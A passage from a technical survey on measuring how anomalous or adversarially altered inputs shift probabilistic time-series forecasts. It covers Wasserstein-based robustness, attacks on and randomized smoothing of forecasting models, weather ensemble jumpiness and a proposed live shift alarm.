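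Another objection is that invented scenarios are less realistic than documented events. The reply is that realism depends on having the right structure, and that too few failures of each kind have been documented to test models on. That seems right, but someone still has to check the structure against real records, as the simulated series without a daily cycle showed. The last objection is that teams will tune their models to published parameters. The proposed remedy is to withhold some parameter combinations until the test, which should work if they differ enough from the published ones.

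TS-Fault implements much of this proposal, with 21 models, six datasets and five levels of difficulty. The table shows four of the models, and its last four columns give the percentage rise in mean squared error for each type of fault.

| Model | Clean error | Error with faults | Mistimed shock | Broken relations | Regime change with gaps | Spreading fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last value | 1.24 | 129.5 | 0 | 0 | 27,400 | 2,100 |
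| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 21.6 | 6 | 0 | 15,300 | 465 |
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 162.7 | 8 | 1 | 87,200 | 10,200 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are the most fragile, since all three they tested had average errors above 150 with faults. The results for repeating the last value suggest a more cautious interpretation. That method's error can rise only if the fault changes the last value, so the regime changes must have moved the end of the history very far from the recorded future. A model that follows the recent level will then have an enormous error, even if following it was reasonable.

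The LSTM, an older type of neural network, may be robust, or it may just respond weakly to changes in level. Its error on clean inputs is 63% higher than that of N-BEATS, which fits the second explanation. Distinguishing between the two would require measuring how much its forecasts change from one ordinary history to another.

The choice of summary statistic also affects the robustness ranking. Repeating the last value had an average error of 129.5, but it ranked fourth out of 21 by median percentage rise in error, because half of the tests had no effect on it.

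### Models that hardly respond to their input

Tests without anomalies provide some evidence about insensitivity. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 kinds of simple series, such as straight lines, sine waves and exponential growth. All three tended to pull their forecasts towards the historical mean, and they underestimated exponential growth.

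They also made little use of covariates, which are additional series supplied to help the forecast. In one test, the covariate was a shifted copy of the target that revealed its future exactly. On random walks, adding it reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value. Another test used two gauges on the Delaware River, where changes in water level take about 14 hours to travel from one to the other. Adding the other gauge's readings reduced the MASE of DLinear, a model with 840 parameters, by 24%, but that of Chronos-2 by only 6%.

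If the informative gauge failed, Chronos-2's forecasts would probably change very little, because the model was barely using the gauge. In an insertion test, this would look like robustness. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such series improved the use of covariates, which might well make the model more sensitive to faults in them.

### Reading a dose-response report

A dose-response report plots the results of repeating the test with anomalies of increasing size or number. The shape of the curve often depends on the type of anomaly. In the noise tests of *EIDOS*, raising the probability of an impulse from 0 to 0.2 in four equal steps increased Chronos-2's scaled CRPS by 0.057, 0.097, 0.148 and 0.204, so each step worsened the forecasts more than the one before. With Gaussian noise on every reading, four equal steps up to 0.8 standard deviations added 0.042, 0.061, 0.069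 and 0.072.

Error doesn't always rise as noise increases. *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation* (2026) reports that the Informer network's error peaked at a medium noise level and then fell, while the Crossformer network's error fell throughout. An error curve alone doesn't show why this happens.

Suppose the substation's operators add spikes of different sizes to the latest reading and average the results over many similar hours. Actual demand in the next hour follows a normal distribution with a mean of 51 megawatts and a standard deviation of 2. The clean forecast has the right spread, but its mean is 1 megawatt too low. The response of this invented forecaster is as follows, with all figures in megawatts:

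| Spike | Forecast mean | Forecast standard deviation | W1 | Shift part | Dispersion part | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 51 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 52 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 54 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.29 |
| 50 | 54 | 6 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 52 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.72 |
| 350 | 50 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.29 |

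The curves of W1 and CRPS against spike size diverge in three places. The first is at small spikes, where W1 rises but CRPS falls because the spike happens to correct the forecast's bias. At a spike of 10 megawatts, CRPS is back at its clean value, so relative CRPS is exactly 1, although the forecast has moved by 2 megawatts. If the clean forecast had been unbiased, the same move would have raised CRPS from 1.13 to 1.67.

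The curves diverge again between 20 and 50 megawatts, where W1 rises and CRPS falls slightly. The mean of the forecast is 54 at both sizes, but the standard deviation is three times as large at 50 megawatts. The forecast is therefore less certain, which is a better response to a doubtful reading than confidently predicting 54. Splitting W1 into its parts shows this loss of certainty, though the shift part falls even while the mean stays at 54.

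With a spike of 350 megawatts, CRPS is within 2% of its clean value, but W1 is still 0.8 megawatts, all of it from dispersion, and the forecast is 50% wider than the clean one. Someone who saw only the errors might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had recognised the reading as false and ignored it. An operator who buys reserve power in proportion to the forecast's standard deviation would buy 50% more.

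## Worst-case input changes: proofs and adversarial tests

An insertion test covers only the anomalies that someone thought to try. In the dose-response example, the invented forecaster's forecast moved furthest after a 50-megawatt spike, which a team testing only 350 megawatts would have missed. A worst-case test considers every input change up to a certain size. Searching for the most damaging change gives a lower limit on the worst case, because a better search might find something worse. Proving that no change up to that size can move the forecast beyond some distance gives an upper limit.

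### Attacks on one number

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, were the first to search for such changes in forecasters that return distributions. Their attacker cares about a single number χ computed from the future path, such as electricity consumption 18 hours ahead or the payoff of a stock option. The attacker picks a target for the expected value of χ and looks for a change δ to the history that brings the forecast close to it, while keeping the relative size of the change,

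‖δ‖ₓ = ( Σ (δ_i/x_i)² )^(1/2),

below a limit. Each reading's change counts as a share of that reading.

The search must estimate how the expected value responds to a small change in each reading, and sampled paths make this estimate noisy. The search worked much better when the random draws behind the paths stayed fixed while the history changed, the same idea as using common random numbers to measure W1.

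One test used hourly consumption data from 370 electricity customers, with 168 hours of history and a 24-hour forecast. With a size limit of 1.0, which allows a change of 100% to one reading or about 8% to all 168, the attack made the forecast for hour 18 at least 20% too low in 70% of cases. The altered forecasts often stayed close to the original ones for the first few hours and then dropped below them, so someone who checked only the next hour would have noticed little. In the stock market test, a limit of 0.016 turned a profitable trading strategy into a losing one. That limit allows a 1.6% change to a single price, but the attacker could alter the history of every stock.

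The expected value for hour 18 can't change by more than the W1 distance between the clean and altered forecasts for that hour. An attack that shifts this expected value therefore shows that W1 is at least as large as the shift. W1 may be much larger, because the shift doesn't reflect any widening of the forecast.

### Robustness as a limit on W1

Yoon and colleagues turned this into a definition that doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of χ. Let d be the size of the input change, and let μ_t and μ′_t be the two predictive distributions for future step t. The forecaster is ε–η robust at a history if, provided that d < η,

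W1(μ_t, μ′_t) < ε for every t = 1, …, τ.

In the substation example, the false reading was about 350 megawatts too high and W1 was 6 megawatts, so the forecaster isn't robust at this history for ε = 5 and η = 400. This spike doesn't rule out robustness for ε = 10, but another change of the same size might.

Yoon and colleagues chose W1 partly because it compares quantiles and partly because its dual form covers every statistic of limited slope that an attacker might choose. Strictly, the second reason supports a W1 between whole paths, because the attacker's statistic may depend on several hours, but the definition compares one hour at a time. In the earlier example, where the values at two hours are standard normal and go from always equal to independent, the expected peak rises by 0.56 although W1 is zero at both hours.

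#### When a new reading arrives

A forecast also changes when the history grows. Suppose an operator forecasts hours 1 to 24, then receives the reading for hour 1 and forecasts hours 2 to 25. The first entries of the two forecasts are for different hours, so Yoon and colleagues drop the hours already observed from the old forecast and compare only the hours that both forecasts cover. They measure the size of the input change as the distance between the new reading and the model's point forecast for that hour, so a reading that the model predicted exactly counts as no change.

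This is a sensible way to line up two forecasts, but the robustness requirement built on it is questionable. Take the earlier process in which each hour's deviation from average demand is 0.8 times the last one, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. The correct forecast for two hours ahead has a standard deviation of 1.28 megawatts. Once the first hour's reading arrives, the standard deviation falls to 1 megawatt, even if the reading was exactly as predicted. W1 between the two forecasts is then 0.22 megawatts for an input change of zero, so a perfect forecaster fails the definition for any ε below 0.22.

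### Averaging over noisy histories

Yoon and colleagues also provide a way of obtaining guarantees, called randomized smoothing, which researchers had developed earlier for image classifiers. It works with any trained model that returns sampled paths:

1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every reading in the history.
2. Draw one path from the model's forecast for this noisy history.
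3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are enough paths.

The collected paths are draws from the smoothed forecast. Its CDF for a history x, written H_x, is the average of the model's CDFs over all noisy versions of x.

Smoothing helps most when a model reacts abruptly. Suppose a model predicts exactly 50 megawatts if the last reading is below 55, and 60 otherwise. Changing the reading from 54.9 to 55.1 moves its forecast by 10 megawatts. With smoothing noise of 5 megawatts, the same change raises the probability of 60 only from 49.2% to 50.8%, so W1 between the two forecasts is 0.16 megawatts.

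The theorem limits how fast W1 can grow as the history starts to change. For a forecast of one future value,

limsup W1(H_x, H_{x+δ}) / ‖δ‖ ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(H_x(r))) dr, as ‖δ‖ → 0.

Here φ and Φ are the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution, and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the summed squared changes. The proof first bounds how fast H_x(r) can change for each value r. H_x(r) is an average of numbers between 0 and 1 over a normal distribution of histories, and moving the centre of that distribution changes the average at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(H_x(r)))/σ. Since W1 is the area between the CDFs, integrating this rate over all r gives the limit. In the example with the jump at 55 megawatts, the limit equals the true rate at a reading of 55, where both are 0.8 megawatts per megawatt.

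The same step of the proof also bounds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The function φ never exceeds 0.4, so the probability of crossing any threshold can't change by more than 0.4‖δ‖/σ. This holds for any model, however heavy its tails.

For W1, the tails do matter. The local theorem requires the integral to stay bounded for all histories close to x. Yoon and colleagues make a stronger assumption to get a single constant C such that W1 ≤ C‖δ‖ for every history and every change δ. They assume that the probability of the forecast exceeding r in absolute value stays below some function of r that has a finite integral and is the same for all histories. Fixed limits on the forecast's mean and variance are enough to guarantee this. But many forecasting models rescale each history and then return to the original units, so the mean of their forecast can grow without limit as the readings grow. These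 models don't meet the condition unless their output is capped, although the local theorem may still apply.

The result extends to several hours by treating each hour separately. It therefore doesn't limit changes in how the hours depend on each other.

### What smoothing costs, and where the guarantee stops helping

If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is s/σ. More smoothing noise seems to make the forecast more robust, but also widens it.

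For the process with the factor of 0.8, the correct one-hour forecast changes by 0.8 megawatts for each megawatt of change in the last reading. Smoothing doesn't alter this, because the noise averages out in the mean.

| Smoothing noise σ (MW) | Forecast standard deviation | Guaranteed limit on W1 per MW | Actual W1 per MW | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
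| 10 | 8.06 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.93 |

Increasing the noise from 1 to 10 megawatts improves the guarantee by more than a third, but makes the forecast far worse and no more stable. A guarantee like this has to be reported with a measure of accuracy, because a forecaster that ignores its input has a perfect guarantee of zero change, even if its forecasts are poor.

The guarantee can also be useless for large anomalies. Suppose every forecast a model could give lies between 0 and 100 megawatts, and the smoothing noise is 10 megawatts. The limit is then about 4 megawatts of W1 per megawatt of input change. For a false reading that is 350 megawatts too high, the limit is 1,400 megawatts, but no two of these forecasts can be more than 100 megawatts apart anyway. The smoothing noise would have to be hundreds of megawatts for the limit to be useful here.

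For newly arrived readings, Yoon and colleagues use a variant that adds noise only to the hours after the original history and carries forward the mean forecast of each unobserved hour instead of a sampled value. With noise s, the two-hour forecast in the example has a variance of 1 + 0.64s² both before and after the first reading arrives. The correct variances are 1.64 before and 1 after, so no choice of s gets both right. The forecast is more consistent partly because it no longer becomes more certain when the first reading arrives, although it should.

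Forecasters that output a normal distribution allow a simpler guarantee. If an input change of size ‖δ‖ can move the mean by at most A‖δ‖ and the standard deviation by at most B‖δ‖, the closed-form formula for W2 between normal distributions gives W2 ≤ √(A² + B²) ‖δ‖. For a large neural network, it is hard to find values of A and B small enough to be useful.

### The tests on DeepAR

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a neural network from Amazon that samples future paths one step at a time. They also tested training the network on data with added noise, which comes with no guarantee, and combining this training with smoothing. In both of their experiments, they measured the normalized deviation of point forecasts rather than W1, but they used a different reference in each.

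The first used the actual outcome as the reference and the attack by Dang-Nhu and colleagues. For the last forecast step, the table shows the error before and after an attack of relative size up to 1.0, averaged over ten trained networks.

| Data | Standard | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.036 → 0.210 | 0.043 → 0.192 | 0.022 → 0.117 | 0.023 → 0.099 |
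| M4 daily series | 0.062 → 0.376 | 0.065 → 0.327 | 0.056 → 0.219 | 0.055 → 0.194 |
| Traffic | 0.183 → 0.435 | 0.229 → 0.389 | 0.179 → 0.378 | 0.213 → 0.348 |
| Electricity | 0.093 → 0.403 | 0.093 → 0.401 | 0.086 → 0.306 | 0.086 → 0.307 |

Training with noise helped more than smoothing on all four datasets, even though it has no guarantee, and it didn't reduce accuracy on clean data in these tests. Smoothing made clean traffic forecasts 25% worse, which isn't surprising given that the noise had a standard deviation of half of each reading. On electricity, the noise was a fifth as large and smoothing had almost no effect. Training with noise lost its advantage under the strongest attacks on the M4 series, where its error at an attack size of 1.4 was 0.493, against 0.442 for the standard network. On the other three datasets, it still had the lower error at that size.

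In the second experiment, Yoon and colleagues appended one reading equal to a multiple of the true next value and measured how far the point forecasts for the following steps moved from the model's earlier forecast. This comparison doesn't use outcomes, so it measures a forecast shift, though they don't call it that.

| Appended reading | M4: standard | M4: smoothed | M4: trained with noise | Electricity: standard | Electricity: smoothed | Electricity: trained with noise |
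|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Twice the true value | 0.269 | 0.185 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Ten times the true value | 0.723 | 0.681 | 0.619 | 0.435 | 0.379 | 0.291 |

A value of 0.723 means that the point forecasts moved by 72% of their original size. The forecasts of even the most stable version for M4, which combined noisy training with smoothing, moved by 60% after the tenfold reading, a value that a person would see as an obvious error. On M4, a true reading moved the smoothed network's forecast about five times as far as the standard network's.

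If the point forecast is the mean, it moves by at most W1, so these figures understate how far the whole distribution shifts. The size of this gap matters especially for smoothing, which tends to widen forecasts. DeepAR returned 100 sampled paths in every run, and sorting them would have given W1 with almost no extra computation.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends the attacks and the smoothing defence to several related series. In this setting, an attacker can distort the forecast for one series by changing a few of the others, without altering that series' own history. At the substation, a check of the meter's own readings would therefore find nothing wrong.

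### Six foundation models under attack

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, on six foundation models and eight datasets. The models received 128 past values. An attacker could change the most recent quarter, half or three quarters of these values, or all of them, and could shift each value by up to a fixed limit.

The formula oddly sets the limit as a multiple of the history's variance, not its standard deviation, so the size of the limit relative to the data depends on the units. If the standard deviation is 5 megawatts and the multiple is 0.5, an attacker may change each reading by up to 12.5 megawatts, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the same demand is recorded in kilowatts, the limit becomes 2,500 standard deviations. If the experiments followed the formula without first rescaling the data, the attacks on different datasets weren't equally strong, and only comparisons between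 models on the same dataset are safe.

Some attacks used the model's gradients, which requires full access to it. Others only sent inputs to the model and observed its forecasts. The table shows the published RED values averaged over the eight datasets. A RED of 1 means the error doubled.

| Model | Attack with gradients | Attack with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.24 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
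| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Chronos | – | 0.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.35 |

TimesFM had by far the largest increase in error, although it was among the most accurate models on clean data. On electricity, its error rose to more than seven times the size of the quantity it was forecasting. UniTS was nearly as accurate on clean data and much more stable, so its low RED doesn't come from dividing by a large clean error. Zhang and colleagues think training on several tasks may explain UniTS's stability, but they didn't test this separately.

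The result for TimeMoE shows why attacks give only a lower limit on the worst-case damage. The gradient-based search had more information than the query-based one but did less damage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's internal routing, which sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network, disrupts the gradients. TimeMoE's true worst case is at least as bad as the second column, and probably worse. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, which blocks ordinary gradient attacks. The dashes in the table mean that nobody has measured how these two models respond to such attacks, so they aren't evidence of robustness.

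Using CRPS instead of absolute error gave similar rankings. The two scores are identical for TimeMoE and UniTS because these models return single numbers, for which CRPS equals absolute error. Only Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS return distributions, so the study contains little evidence on how attacks affect a forecast's spread.

#### Steering the forecast to a target

In other tests, the attacker tried to steer the forecast towards a chosen target, such as the clean forecast turned upside down or with a drift added. RED then gives the share of the gap between the clean forecast and the target that the attack closed. Gradient attacks on TimesFM closed almost 80% of the gap when the target had a drift added. The forecast must have moved by at least the share of the gap that was closed, so RED gives a lower limit on the forecast shift without using observed outcomes.

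An attack that fails to bring the forecast closer to its target can still change the forecast a lot. When the target differed from the clean forecast only in its last quarter, UniTS scored −6.2, which counts as a failed attack. But the forecast ended up seven times as far from the target as it began, so it had moved by at least six times the original gap. This matters for meter faults because they can do damage without controlling where the forecast moves.

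#### Position, history length and model size

The forecasts were most sensitive to the readings just before the forecast period. Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient for every past value and counted how often each position was among the 25 most influential. Moirai's forecasts were also sensitive to values at regularly spaced positions, perhaps because the model processes its input in patches.

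Longer histories improved accuracy on clean inputs, but when the attacker could change half of the past values, going from 128 to 512 values raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. The attacker could then change 256 values instead of 64, so the attack could be twice as large in Euclidean length. A fairer comparison would have kept the number of altered values fixed, and it isn't clear how much of the increase would remain.

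Larger versions of a model were usually more vulnerable to attacks that used its gradients. The 500-million-parameter TimesFM was less vulnerable than the 200-million-parameter one, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its poor accuracy on clean inputs, which makes any relative increase in error look smaller. Size had no consistent effect on vulnerability to attacks that could only query the model.

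In the study's second version, from December 2025, Zhang and colleagues added the finding that fine-tuning a model on attacked inputs made it substantially more robust with little overhead, even when the inputs came from a different domain. Before using such a model, an operator would want to know whether it still responds to real changes in its inputs.

### What a worst case says about an accident

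An accidental fault within the size limit can't move the forecast more than the worst case does, and it may move it far less. Suppose the forecast's mean is a weighted sum of 168 past readings. Random noise of a given Euclidean length typically moves the mean only about a thirteenth (1/√168) as far as the worst-case change of the same length. But if the forecast depends almost entirely on the last reading, a spike in that reading is nearly the worst case. The sensitivity of forecasts to recent readings suggests that real models fall between these two cases, and closer to the second when a fault has just occurred.

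Many accidental faults also fall outside the limits. Raising a reading from 50 to 400 megawatts is a change of relative size 7, five times the largest attack on DeepAR. Euclidean length is also a poor guide to how plausible a fault is. A miscalibrated meter that adds 10 megawatts to each of 168 readings makes a change of length 130, the same as a single spike of 130 megawatts. Missing blocks of readings have no natural length.

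The more basic objection is that a limit on W1 applies to true readings as well as false ones. In the process with the factor of 0.8, a real surge of 10 megawatts should raise the next forecast by 8 megawatts. If a forecaster's guaranteed limit is 0.1 megawatts per megawatt of input change, its forecast can rise by at most 1 megawatt. Any limit below 0.8 prevents the correct response to a real surge, so a low worst-case shift is only desirable for changes known to be false.

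For accidents, it seems more useful to search over faults that a meter could produce. A single false reading can be in any of 168 positions, and 20 sizes would cover the range well. That makes 3,360 forecasts, which is few enough to run them all, without gradients or other special access to the model. The largest W1 among them is the exact worst case for those faults, apart from sampling noise, and the average W1 measures the effect of a typical one.

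## Real disruptions and forecasts in use

When the input history includes a real event such as Winter Storm Uri, there is no clean input and therefore no clean forecast F. To measure how far the storm moved the forecast, one must compare the altered forecast G with a substitute for F.

### Substitutes for the clean forecast

An operator may have up to three substitutes: the model's previous forecast for the same hour, a forecast from a repaired history, and another forecaster's distribution. If S is the substitute, the triangle inequality for W1 gives

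|W1(S, G) − W1(F, G)| ≤ W1(S, F).

The measured shift is therefore wrong by at most the distance between the substitute and the missing clean forecast. Nobody can compute that distance, but its causes are fairly clear.

A comparison with the previous forecast includes changes that the anomaly did not cause, because the previous forecast lacks all the data that has arrived since. In the earlier demand process with the factor of 0.8, even an ordinary reading moves the next forecast's mean by 0.8 megawatts for each megawatt by which the reading differs from its expected value. The forecast also narrows as its hour approaches.

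Repairing the history adds the repair's own error to the measured shift in the forecast. Suppose demand was really 1.5 megawatts above average, the meter logged 10 above, and the operator replaces that reading with the average. The measured shift is 8 megawatts, but the true shift is 6.8. The forecast from the repaired history will also be too narrow, because the model treats the filled-in value as a real reading. If the surge was real, the repair removes a correct reading.

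Another forecaster's distribution differs from F even on days without anomalies, because the two models differ. Comparing the two can also miss a shift completely. If both models receive the same false reading and both forecasts rise by 6 megawatts, the distance between them stays the same.

### How much weather forecasts change from one run to the next

*Beyond Accuracy: A Stability-Aware Metric for Multi-Horizon Forecasting* (2026) traces the systematic study of forecast revisions to meteorology. Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the resulting ensemble as draws from a predictive distribution. They can then compare each new ensemble with the previous one for the same date.

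In *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020) measured how much successive forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) changed. They used daily forecasts, up to 15 days ahead, of two large pressure patterns over the Atlantic and Europe on 361 winter days. They compared forecasts using the Cramér distance, which is the divergence associated with the CRPS. Their divergence index takes the average distance between successive forecasts and subtracts a share of the distance between the first and last, so forecasts that repeatedly reverse score higher than forecasts that move steadily in one direction.

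For the North Atlantic Oscillation, one of the two patterns, the index averaged 0.01 for the full ensemble, 0.14 for the ensemble mean and 0.42 for a single run. The ensemble mean was steadier than the single run. The gap between the mean and the full ensemble is less informative, because the same shift produces a smaller Cramér distance between overlapping distributions than between single numbers (0.27 compared with 1 in pair A).

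The largest jumps in the full ensemble tended to occur seven to nine days ahead. At longer range, each ensemble looks much like the ordinary winter climate, so there is little to revise. An alarm threshold should therefore depend on the forecast's lead time.

One of the worst cases concerned 14 December 2018. Forecasts from 5 and 9 December correctly predicted a blocking pattern over Scandinavia, but the one from 7 December didn't. However, when Richardson and colleagues followed the forecast patterns day by day, the 7 December forecast matched the real weather up to 11 December better than the 5 December forecast, which had reached the right pattern through the wrong sequence of patterns. In *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, a thesis that includes this study, Richardson (2024) counts such jumps among the key issues limiting the use of ensemble forecasts.

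#### Hurricanes

Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, compared three weather centres over the 2019 to 2021 seasons. They measured each storm's predicted position at right angles to its actual track, and the change in that position between forecasts issued 12 hours apart. These were the average revisions:

| Forecasts compared | Change in ensemble mean | Cramér distance |
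|---|---|---|
| 120 and 108 hours ahead | 80–90 km | 20–25 km |
| 72 and 60 hours ahead | about 50 km | 10–15 km |

Some of this is sampling noise. ECMWF's ensemble had 51 members, and five days ahead their average distance from the ensemble mean was about 175 kilometres. If forecasts with that spread were normally distributed, chance would produce a Cramér distance of about 5 kilometres between two 51-member ensembles and about 12 kilometres between two 21-member ensembles. The US centre had 21 members at first and was the jumpiest of the three. After an upgrade that raised the number to 31 and widened the spread, the differences between the centres were no longer significant.

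Before Hurricane Laura's landfall in August 2020, ECMWF's forecasts swung back and forth between the western and central Gulf coast. The other two centres' forecasts did not. This was typical, since only one case was an outlier on the divergence index for more than one centre. Such jumps therefore probably came more from the individual systems, or from chance, than from the weather.

At individual lead times, the correlation between the size of the latest revision and the CRPS ranged from −0.01 to 0.42. The ensemble's spread nearly always correlated more strongly with the CRPS, at 0.27 to 0.67. Averaged over a whole sequence of forecasts, the size of revisions correlated more strongly with error, at 0.54 to 0.67. Part of that correlation may arise because a sequence that starts far from the truth and then moves toward it has both large revisions and a large average error. The divergence index,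 which discounts such trends, had a zero or negative correlation with error. Richardson and colleagues advise users not to treat consistent forecasts as a sign of reliability.

They also found that the average distance between successive forecasts was about equal to the average fall in CRPS. The earlier result about the Cramér distance implies this equality if each new forecast is correct given what is known by then, so the agreement suggests that the revisions were justified on average. The same check would be useful to any forecaster, since a model whose forecasts move much further than its score improves is probably reacting to noise.

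Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill and Consistency of ECMWF Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Genesis*, tracked the forecast probability that each of 97 storms would form, using the absolute change in probability as the distance between forecasts. The jumpiest cases were in the central and eastern Atlantic, where the forecasts were also more skilful. This makes sense because a model that consistently misses a storm gives it a probability near zero every time, so its forecasts barely change.

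Machine-learning models may revise their forecasts less. *AICON* (2026) reports that an operational machine-learning model's surface forecasts for April 2026 were significantly more consistent than those of ICON, a conventional model. The comparison used a flip-flop index, which adds up the revisions that move a single forecast further from the eventual value, so it doesn't measure changes in a distribution. Smoother forecasts would also score well.

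### Disagreement between economic forecasters

Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill (2021), in *Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts*, used Wasserstein distances to measure disagreement among forecasters. They find the central distribution with the smallest average squared W2 distance to all the forecasts, and use that average as their measure. For normal forecasts, it equals the variance of the forecasters' means plus the variance of their standard deviations.

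They applied it to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 2001 to 2019, which had roughly 50 respondents a quarter. Disagreement about inflation and economic growth increased with the forecast horizon and then levelled off. Nearly all of it came from differences in the forecasts' means and standard deviations, and little from differences in shape. For inflation, forecasters agreed more about the mean five years ahead than five or six quarters ahead, perhaps because the bank had a public target of just under 2%. But they disagreed more about how uncertain inflation was five years ahead, which a comparison of point forecasts would not have shown.

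In their other application, Cumings-Menon and colleagues simulated 21 forecasters who fitted the same model to US data and differed only in how many past quarters they used, from 50 to 150. Disagreement about the means peaked around 2004, 2009 and 2015, which they explain by the different weights that forecasters with short and long histories give to new information. When one such forecaster serves as the baseline for another, the distance between them measures how differently they responded to a shock, and it could be small even if both responded strongly. Disagreement about the spread declined over the whole period, mostly because volatile quarters from before 1985 were dropping out of the longer histories. An operator who used one of these forecasters to monitor another would therefore have seen the distance change because of data from decades earlier.

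### Climate models and a survey experiment

Resin and colleagues applied their split of W1 into shift and dispersion to two real comparisons. In one, they compared 29 climate models with observed monthly maximum temperatures in European summers from 1979 to 2005, on a grid of 136 cells. For most models, one direction of shift clearly dominated, so the model was systematically too hot or too cold. The models' distributions were also consistently wider than the observed ones. HadGEM2-ES was too hot in some places and too cold in others, so its upward and downward shifts were similar in size and would have cancelled in a signed average.

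HadCM3 ranked considerably worse under W1 than under the Cramér distance, which gives little weight to the model's excess dispersion.

The other comparison is closer to a test of anomalous input. Becker, Duersch and Eife asked people in an online survey to assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation, and randomly varied the ranges. Since the ranges contain no news about inflation, the answers shouldn't depend on them. Because the ranges were assigned at random, the people who saw the standard ones also provide the missing clean forecast, at least for the group average. The table shows how far the average answer moved, in percentage points of inflation.

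| Change to the ranges | W1 | Shift | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up by 12 points | 2.03 | 1.63 up | 0.30 wider, 0.10 narrower |
| Moved down by 12 points | 4.56 | 1.82 down | 2.73 wider |
| Half as wide | 0.86 | 0.08 down | 0.78 narrower |
| Four times as wide | 5.06 | 0.36 up | 4.70 wider |

The main component is the expected one in every row except the second. In that row, the ranges covered mostly low or negative inflation while prices were rising fast, so they cut off values that many people considered likely. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about the open-ended top range.

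### Errors during the pandemic and Winter Storm Uri

The evidence from large disruptions consists mostly of forecast errors. Zhao and colleagues report that well-calibrated electricity demand models made errors several times their usual size during the COVID-19 lockdowns. For consumer goods, *Beyond recency and magnitude* cites a benchmark by the software company E2open, in which almost half of all sales volume was exposed to extreme error at the peak in spring 2020. The paper excludes 2020 from its own analysis.

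Figures like these combine errors made before the anomaly appears in a model's input with errors made after. Suppose demand at the substation falls overnight from 50 to 40 megawatts and stays there. The first day's forecast of 50 is wrong by 10, but handling the history differently could not have helped, because it contained nothing anomalous yet. On the second day, a model that follows the new readings might forecast 42, while one that ignores them still forecasts 50. Only the second day tests how the models handle anomalous input. To separate the two kinds of error, a study would have to report errors day by day, along with the revisions to the forecasts.

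Errors during Winter Storm Uri are even harder to interpret. Power plants froze while demand hit a record and sensors failed, and the resulting blackout lasted days and affected millions of people, according to Zhao and colleagues. In a blackout, meters record the electricity delivered, not what people would have used. If customers wanted 60 megawatts and the grid could supply only 35, a perfect forecast of demand would be recorded as 25 megawatts too high. The low readings then become part of the input history for later forecasts, and a model may treat them as low demand.

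### Anomalies that are easy to forecast

Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, tested whether five families of foundation models, including Chronos and TimesFM, could detect anomalies from their errors. The models did no better than one-line formulas such as the variance of recent readings or the squared difference between a reading and its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues conclude that anomalies aren't consistently harder for these models to forecast or reconstruct, which would make a large forecast error an unreliable sign of an anomaly. In *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026), Chronos beat each of three squared-difference formulas on only about a quarter of 361 series from ten datasets.

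A small forecast error is weak evidence that a reading is sound, because anomalous readings can be easy to predict. A stuck sensor, for example, repeats the same value. A model may also forecast another spike after several recent ones, as Chronos sometimes did in the sine-wave tests. Errors may also be large just because the hour was hard to predict.

An alarm based on forecast shift instead detects when new readings change the forecast, whether or not they were surprising. If a model responds in proportion to each surprise, the two alarms go off together and miss the same anomalies. But if a model ignores implausible spikes, a reading of 400 megawatts would cause a huge error but no shift, and the operator could keep using the forecast while someone repairs the meter.

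### Monitoring forecast shift live

An operator could set up a shift alarm as follows:

1. Save every forecast, and when a new one arrives, compute W1 between it and the previous forecast for the same hour.
2. Compare the result with past revisions made equally far ahead, ideally at the same time of day and year.
3. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a high percentile of those revisions.
4. After an alarm, forecast again with the suspicious readings hidden, and compute W1 between that forecast and G.

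The last step uses a repaired history to check a result based on the previous forecast. If hiding the readings barely changes the forecast, something else caused the revision.

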